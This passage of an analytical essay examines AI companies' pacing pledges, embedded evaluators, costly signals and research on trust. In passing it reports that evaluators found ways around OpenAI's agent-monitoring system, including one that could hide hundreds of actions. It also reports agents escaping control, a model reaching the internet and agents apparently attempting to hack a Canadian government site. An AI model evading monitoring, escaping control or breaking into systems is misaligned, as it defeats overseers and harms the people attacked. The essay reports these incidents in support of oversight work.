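Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

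If a leader is someone whose followers recognize them as one, Amodei led the companies, at least on evaluators. But others had acted on both ideas before him. METR and Redwood had already piloted embedded evaluation at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement for employees of frontier companies, had 1,134 signatures by July 28, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Amodei turned a demand from the industry's staff into a plan that its chief executives could endorse. In Young's terms, this was more entrepreneurial than intellectual leadership.

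The three rivals' endorsements of slower progress did not require them to slow down. Trump, who would have to help with the second and third steps, refused, and Chinese state media called the plan self-serving.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, called for legislation. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes the law he wants. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait 60 to 90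 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Models above certain capability levels could go ahead only with matching improvements in safety.

Amodei calls his wider strategy a "race to the top", in which a company leads by example, showing that a safe practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers makes rivals adopt it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. OpenAI's pledge on evaluators fits this strategy, but its earlier pilot makes it hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced the pledge.

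### Self-interest and sacrifice

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay, and some readers took it for marketing. The sale on November 19 raised $81 billion. A reputation for caution could attract some investors, and a warning that AI may soon be able to overrun the internet also advertises how powerful the technology is. A slowdown might suit Anthropic too, since weaker rivals would find it harder to catch up. These motives are plausible, but the share sale can't explain the second essay, which was published 11 days later.

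Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, made a broader case against the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another post by Mowshowitz, describes Calvin's case and Amodei's reply. Calvin pointed to about $500 billion in deals for computing power and to heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before the call for a slowdown. The deals and spending still show the size of the business Anthropic now proposes to restrain.

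Calvin's most serious charge concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules on the safeguards it needs as its models improve. In version 3, the company dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. That flexibility may be sensible management, but it means the policy does little to bind the company.

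Anthropic had also given Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. In the November essay he argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

He also gave a list of his own, of decisions that had cost Anthropic money or political favor in the past year:

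- It supported California's law on frontier AI when regulation was unpopular.
- It blocks so many biology questions, to prevent misuse for weapons, that legitimate researchers complain and competitors advertise their looser rules.
- It refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control.
- It held back its Mythos model.

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. In April it gave Mythos to a limited group of partners so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use them. Amodei thinks the delay used up a significant part of Anthropic's several-month lead. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz explains that he believed the company partly because it had demonstrated real software flaws and large technology and security firms were cooperating with it.

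Anthropic's hesitation to sell Mythos is therefore the best-supported sacrifice on the list. It is imperfect evidence of concern for others, because a purely selfish company might also have hesitated to sell a tool that could set off a wave of break-ins. Mowshowitz thinks circumstances left Anthropic little choice in several of its decisions.

### Delays and pauses as costly signals

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and no particular incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before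 using a newly trained model for AI research.

In Quek's terms, most of what the two companies did was to sink costs.

| Act | Kind of signal | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Sunk cost | A company indifferent to safety would also stop to close a hole in its own security |
| OpenAI's halt to the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sunk cost | Its own researchers had already objected |
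| Anthropic's delay of Mythos, February to June | Sunk cost | For the first two months, outsiders have only Anthropic's word |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | Sunk cost | Nobody outside can confirm the original date |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Installment cost | Anthropic decides when it ends |
| Embedded evaluators at both companies | Installment cost | The companies control access and can remove findings |
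| Public pledges, including the White House Accord | Tying hands | The companies can rewrite or drop them |

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that it can stop. Axios reported in August that the first would last two weeks and cover some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость* links the September pause to a series of incidents with agents that had escaped control. Because both pauses followed failures, they show little about whether OpenAI would slow down for a danger that had not yet caused one.

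Anthropic's postponement is more informative in that respect, because no incident forced it. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks small compared with the company's recent acceleration. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the company lost six full weeks in a year, it would make as much progress in the other 46 as it had previously made in about 92.

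Investors did not clearly object to the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed. If a delay doesn't hurt the company, an insincere company can easily imitate it.

The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The legal rule would cover only much more capable models, though, and a company gives up more by waiting alone than with its rivals. But Anthropic is still asking others for more than it has done itself. Amodei also describes the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

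Neither company has made much use of reducible costs. A developer could, for example, place shares in escrow and recover them only if outside evaluators confirmed that it kept to an announced delay.

### What evaluators could see and say

Embedded evaluators could in principle check most of the claims in that table, including the planned date of a training run, but the early arrangements fell short of this.

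METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for the OpenAI pilot. OpenAI gave them deep access to its code, documents and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their computers never left the building. The researchers found several ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but that they did not verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the public summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

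METR's first review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was narrower still, drawing only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a foreign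 government that had read only that version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

METR had much more access for its November review of AI's role in speeding up AI research. It analyzed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, but this time METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic defines the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) shows that it had updated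 the threshold since its previous risk report.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker one to keep them from a government inspector bound to secrecy.

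The November findings are still among the best evidence in Anthropic's favor. Two weeks before Anthropic's share sale, METR, an outside group, announced that the company was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Anthropic had given METR the data, which a company that wanted only praise would not have done.

METR accepts no payment, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, so it depends on the companies' goodwill, much as Britain's institute does. In a later post on the second essay, Mowshowitz complains that neither company has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will have any effect if nobody has to act on them.

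### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic, OpenAI and five other companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including outside testing and protection of their models against theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had made public. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%.

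A low score means that outsiders could not confirm much of what a company had promised. It does not prove that the company broke a promise, because a company may protect its models well and publish little about how. OpenAI scored high but still had the accident of July 2026, so publishing the right documents is only a rough guide to how well a company controls its models.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below them. Anthropic's revised scaling policy is in tension with that pledge. It is debatable whether the policy breaks it, because the Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds and named nobody to judge compliance. A state that relied on the text had no way to object when a company loosened its rules.

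### What a company can offer an agreement between states

A company can't sign a treaty or promise that its government or competitors will follow. Amodei can carry out his first step alone, but the second needs help from the US government, and the third needs help from the Chinese government as well.

Anthropic loses sales by refusing Chinese customers, and its support for limits on chip exports strains its relations with business partners. Both policies may persuade American officials that the company puts security before profit, but they suggest to Chinese officials that it wants China to fall behind. Anthropic could therefore hardly mediate between the two governments, however sincere Amodei is about safety.

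Developers can be useful in a less prominent role because they know what testing costs, how long an incident can go unnoticed and which limits are practical, much as DuPont knew how soon it could replace CFCs. The terms METR negotiated could be a starting point for inspection rules if governments helped choose the inspectors and received the full reports. Companies could also begin reviewing one another without a treaty, as nuclear operators did through WANO. But WANO had American and Soviet members from the start, while Amodei's second step leaves out Chinese developers.

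A company's failures can also become a diplomatic problem for its government, as Boeing's did. In September the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. If an American developer's agents broke into a foreign ministry, that country would expect an explanation from the US government as well as from the company.

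Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It could let METR publish the conditions it has set for starting the training run and whether it has met them. Other governments would then have more than a date to judge.

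## Surveys and experiments on who is believed and how trust is repaired

If METR did publish Anthropic's conditions, foreign officials' reactions would be hard to predict, because researchers have rarely asked officials whom they believe about AI. Researchers have instead asked the public about AI, diplomats about environmental leadership, and American volunteers about invented scientists and countries. The answers are still useful, though each addresses a slightly different question from the one that matters for a safety agreement.

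### Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Between February and May 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 13,696 adults in 12 countries whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. China was the most trusted, whereas a year earlier the EU had been well ahead and China last (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). The percentages below are medians across countries, so half of the countries were at or above each figure.

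| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 25, ten of them European | 12, mostly middle-income |
| Trust the EU | 53% | 34% |
| Trust the United States | 37% | 35% |
| Trust China | 27% | 43% |

Pew's two surveys, a year apart, don't show that world opinion changed, because they covered different countries and the second included none in Europe. In 2025 more people trusted than distrusted China in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, while only 7% of Japanese and 13% of Americans trusted it. A separate Pew study of 37 countries found that people in middle-income countries tend to view China more favorably than people in rich ones. A survey that replaces Japan and Germany with Pakistan and Bangladesh will therefore favor China even if nobody's opinion has changed. To measure a trend, Pew would have to survey the same countries again.

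The EU's low score in 2026 may partly reflect unfamiliarity. In Sri Lanka, 76% of people who had heard a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who had heard less. In most places with a gap like this, people who had heard less were more likely to say they were unsure, which is different from distrust.

People also tend to trust a country more on AI if they like it in general. In Peru, 57% of people with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavorable view. In Turkey in 2025, the equivalent figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. Trust also varies with political leaning. Among Australians, 53% of those on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left, although both groups were judging the same American record. Few people know much about another country's AI rules, so they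 are more likely to be applying their general opinion of the country to AI than to like the country because of its safety record.

The polls are therefore a poor guide to how much a safety record counts. They are also too early to capture the effect of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July 2026 onward.

The surveys show two difficulties for anyone who wants to lead. The first is that people usually prefer their own government. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country, slightly more than trusted the EU. In half of the countries in the 2026 survey, people trusted their own government more than any of the three outsiders. The second is that the people with the most obvious reason to want a safety agreement may have the least confidence in those offering to lead one. People who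 are mainly worried about AI tend to trust regulators less than people who are mainly excited about it. In Greece, 30% of the worried trusted the EU, compared with 62% of the excited.

A reputation for technical strength doesn't seem to be enough to earn trust. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First. Respondents in 11 of the countries saw China as the leader in AI. The pollsters also subtracted the share of people who distrusted each country's models from the share who trusted them. Japan came first at +22, the United States second at +16 and China tenth at −8. Japan's first place is hard to explain by the strength of its AI. The question was about models, not governments, and someone may distrust a Chinese chatbot without having a view on whether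 Beijing would honor a treaty.

### Whom negotiators recognize as leaders

The closest thing to a measurement of standing are the climate-summit surveys by Parker and Karlsson (2017), which asked participants which countries, groups or organizations had a leading role in the negotiations. Participants could name any number, or none. In 2008, 62% named the European Union, but only 46% did a year later in Copenhagen. The EU regained first place in 2011 and lost it to the United States in 2014. At Paris in 2015, 59% named the United States, 54% China and 41% the EU.

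The American figures are the survey's best evidence on how a country's domestic record affects its recognition as a leader. In 2008, at the end of George W. Bush's presidency, only 19% of official delegates named the United States as a leader. The share more than doubled within a year of Barack Obama's election, although the American economy was no larger. It reached 48% in 2010, fell to 31% in 2012 after Congress had failed to pass a climate law, and rose to 46% in 2014 as Obama turned to regulation that didn't need Congress. Recognition evidently depended on more than power, which hardly changed in those years. But American diplomacy and domestic policy tended to improve and worsen together, so the survey can't separate their effects.

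It also cannot fully separate leadership from importance. A delegate might say that China had "a leading role" because nothing could happen without China, and still not want China to write the text. But *Climate change leaders and followers*, which covers the first four of these summits, found that an actor seeking recognition as a leader had to appear devoted to the common good. A government that describes AI mainly as a race it intends to win may find that difficult.

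Ohler and Delreux, in *Role Perceptions in Global Environmental Negotiations*, dealt with the ambiguity by asking delegates to rate separately how ambitious, how active and how influential each country was. They surveyed 659 delegates at the UN Environment Assembly and at talks on biodiversity and on chemicals and waste in 2018 and 2019. A country rated high on all three counted as a "reformist leader", and one rated active and influential but unambitious counted as a "conservative leader".

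Over 80% of delegates put the EU in the first category, and more than half put Norway and Switzerland there. For the United States, which the survey included only at the Environment Assembly, 44% said reformist leader and 36% said conservative leader. So about 80% saw the United States as active and influential, but they disagreed about what it was using its influence for. Many delegates might see the United States similarly on AI today.

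Norway's result is encouraging for the call it launched with Finland in 2026, because it suggests that negotiators can see a small country as influential, not just well-meaning. I wouldn't rely on it too heavily, though. Only 21% of the invited delegates replied, and they were generous, giving one of the top two marks on a five-point scale about two-thirds of the time. Norway has also worked on environmental treaties for decades but is new to AI.

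The delegates' opinions of some countries depended on the subject. They tended to see South Africa as a reformist leader on biodiversity but as a bystander on chemicals, and they saw China and Japan the other way round. This fits Downs and Jones's argument that a state has several reputations. Europe's high ratings on the environment may therefore not carry over to AI, where European governments have more reason to protect their own companies.

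### Do people listen to those who practice what they preach?

A survey of negotiators can't show whether a country gained recognition because it set an example. Experiments can show whether setting an example has this effect, because the researcher decides who sets the example, but most of them involve individuals rather than countries.

For *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber recruited 3,646 Americans online. Each read about a talk by a distinguished climate researcher who urged the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone in the audience then asked about the speaker's own home. Half of the participants read that it was modest and efficient, and half that it was large, with a high energy bill.

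On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the frugal speaker averaged +0.51 and the extravagant one +0.07. An experiment the same researchers published in 2016 found a similar gap, +0.55 compared with zero. Support for the recommended policy changed much less. It was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the speaker was extravagant, which is about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 22% for credibility. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance.

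Participants who found the speaker credible were far more likely to back the policy. That correlation exaggerates the effect of the speaker's example, because people who already like a carbon tax probably also think better of someone who proposes one. The smaller figure is the better estimate because it comes from random assignment.

If governments react similarly, a poor domestic record would damage a country's credibility as a messenger more than it would reduce support for its proposal. The country might do better to let another country present the proposal.

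Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, measured behavior in a solar campaign that ran in Connecticut between 2012 and 2015. Each participating town had a volunteer organizer who encouraged neighbors to install solar panels. About a third of the organizers installed panels through the program themselves. In the version published in 2018, those who did recruited 62.8% more households than those who did not, across 58 towns. A near-final draft put the gain at 38% across 56 towns, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

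Organizers who bought panels may have been more enthusiastic, and enthusiastic organizers would recruit more people anyway. To account for this, the researchers compared organizers by whether their roofs got enough sun, which affects whether they can install panels but should have nothing to do with their enthusiasm. In the draft, this comparison put the gain at about 27 extra households per town, with a margin of error from 10 to 45. A simpler comparison gave 19.

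The same team then tested why setting an example works. In their first experiment, 200 Americans read an appeal from a solar organizer and rated how likely they would be to install panels, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the organizer had installed panels and 3.97 if not, a standardized effect of 0.75, or three-quarters of the usual spread in people's answers. A third experiment, with 1,206 participants, tested four other unusual habits, including replacing lawns and buying only used goods. The effect was smaller, at 0.33.

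In the second experiment, which matters most for an agreement, 399 participants also read that they had accidentally overheard the organizer speaking in confidence. An organizer who had no panels but privately believed in them scored 4.89, while one who had installed panels but privately thought they weren't worthwhile scored 2.46. Installing panels had worked because it was evidence of what the organizer believed, and it added little once people had better evidence.

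Governments can learn whether other governments are sincere from leaked memos, court filings and evaluators' reports. If a government required audits of its AI companies and a leak showed that its officials thought the audits pointless, few other governments would probably adopt the requirement. Britain doesn't yet require the incident reports it asks of others, but it could still persuade them if they had good independent evidence that it meant what it said.

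### When others take advantage of the example

Unlike a solar organizer, who loses nothing if the neighbors decline, a country or company that restrains itself can lose business to rivals that don't. Economists study this problem with laboratory games in which one player contributes to a common fund before the others.

Suppose four players have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into the fund and divides it equally among them. If the first player puts in $10 and the others put in nothing, the first player finishes with $5 and the others with $15 each. If the others each put in $5, the first player finishes with $12.50 and the others with $17.50 each. Everyone then has more than the $10 they would have kept if nobody had contributed, but the followers gain more than the first player. With these numbers, the first player comes out ahead only if the others give, on average,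 more than a third as much.

In games of this kind, followers usually give more when the first player gives more, but less than the first player gave, so the first player often ends up worse off than the followers. American CFC producers were in a similar position after 1978, while European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. An AI developer that delays a training run alone takes the same risk. It can reduce that risk by keeping the delay short, as Anthropic did, but then other developers would have to do less to match it.

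### Costly signals between invented countries

Quek's experiments on the four kinds of costly signal come nearest to diplomacy. Quek told 1,707 American adults that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of signal at one of three cost levels, from free (0) to extremely costly (10), and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. The scores below run from 0 to 6.

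| Signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, cheap signals scored slightly below free ones. That could be chance, or participants may have thought that a country willing to pay only 2 out of 10 wasn't very determined. Even an expensive installment signal was not reliably more believable than a free one, possibly because participants discounted costs that X had not yet paid. This is discouraging for the use of embedded evaluators as a signal, since their cost is mainly an installment cost.

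Reducible costs look best partly because they started lowest, and at the highest price they scored almost the same as tied hands. A free signal is essentially the same in every row, since X pays nothing whatever it does, yet the scores for free signals range from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap larger than the whole effect of an expensive sunk cost. The wording of each description evidently influenced people a great deal, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them.

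Earlier games that Quek ran for real money produced a more worrying result. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal carried real information, but the other players were equally likely to give way whether or not they received one. An honest actor can therefore pay for a signal that its audience ignores.

These findings all concern threats. A threat becomes believable when whoever makes it seems to have little to lose by carrying it out or a lot to lose by backing down, and the same logic should apply to a promise of restraint. However, people may be more suspicious of a rival's promises than of its threats, especially if they explain away its good conduct as Mercer described. Testing this would require repeating the experiments with promises.

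### Can reform restore trust?

In a second study, Attari and colleagues tested whether a climate researcher could recover from a bad record. They told 1,772 Americans about a researcher who either flew often or had a home that wasted energy. Each participant read that the researcher had not changed, had partly reformed, or had fully reformed.

The unreformed speaker did about as badly as the extravagant speakers in the 2016 experiment, while both reformed versions did about as well as speakers who had always lived frugally. People judged the researcher on present behavior and largely forgave the past. This supports Press's view of reputation over the idea that repairing trust takes a long run of kept promises.

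Regaining credibility also took surprisingly little change. In the partial version of the home story, the speaker had put in efficient light bulbs and adjusted the thermostat, while in the complete version he had moved to a smaller house and installed solar panels. If small reforms earn nearly as much credit as large ones, a developer might be tempted to make only the small ones. Governments judging that developer should be harder to satisfy than Attari's participants were.

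The experiment also tested trust repair under easy conditions. Participants learned of the bad behavior and the reform at the same moment, so they never spent time distrusting the speaker. The story presented the reform as fact, whereas OpenAI's evaluators had only the company's word that it had fixed the flaws they found. Nobody in the story relapsed, but OpenAI did when another model got onto the internet in September. The researchers did not test how long the recovered credibility lasted.

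Repairing trust also depends on whether the failure was one of competence or honesty. In psychology experiments, an apology tends to work better than a denial after a failure of competence, but a denial often works better after an accusation of dishonesty, as long as no proof of guilt appears. The usual explanation is that people find a lie more revealing than a mistake. Even a competent engineer makes mistakes, but most people assume that an honest one doesn't lie, so admitting to a lie makes the engineer look dishonest. Someone who has lost trust by acting selfishly can regain much of it through later good behavior, but less if they also lied about what they did.

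An organization therefore has an incentive to present any failure as a failure of competence, as Anthropic and the Soviet delegation in Vienna did. Such explanations may be true, but an audience should expect to hear them even when they are false. The audience learns more from whether the organization reported the failure before anyone else could, because that bears directly on its honesty.

Denial is much riskier for a government or company whose records may come out later than it appears in laboratory experiments, where the experimenter controls whether proof ever emerges. Once there is proof, the denial becomes a second failure, and this one is clearly a failure of honesty. AI developers keep logs of what their models do, which can be revealed by employees, evaluators or subpoenas.

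### From volunteers to governments

Applying these findings to an AI agreement assumes that officials judge a foreign state roughly as volunteers judge a stranger. There is some support for this. Quek cites an experiment in which a group drawn from the political elite responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. Diplomats, like the volunteers, also have only limited information about one another.

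Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A government that passes a safety law may lose the next election, whereas a climate researcher who moves to a smaller house remains the same person. Volunteers reading a story about solar panels risk nothing by trusting the wrong person, while a government that trusts the wrong rival could lose a great deal, and it has intelligence agencies whose job is to question the rival's claims. The volunteers also had no quarrel with the people they read about. I expect example and reform to have smaller effects between the United States and China than in these studies. The effects may be closer to the measured ones when the countries are already on good terms.

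None of the experiments tested how officials judge an AI developer or its government after an accident. Such a test seems feasible, since researchers from Linköping University and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2026) have run a survey experiment on government delegates and observers who attended the 2024 climate summit in Baku, to learn which reforms of the talks they would support. Researchers could similarly describe an invented AI accident to delegates at the UN. Half would read that the developer's government reported it first, and half that a foreign victim did. The researchers would then ask whether the delegates believed the government's account and, separately, whether they would accept its draft agreement as the basis for talks. This would measure credibility separately from standing, which no poll has yet done for AI.

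The team would need roughly 150 delegates in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33, the size that Kraft-Todd and colleagues found for unfamiliar habits. This is manageable, since Ohler and Delreux got more than twice that many replies in total from three sets of environmental talks, although the smallest produced only 105.
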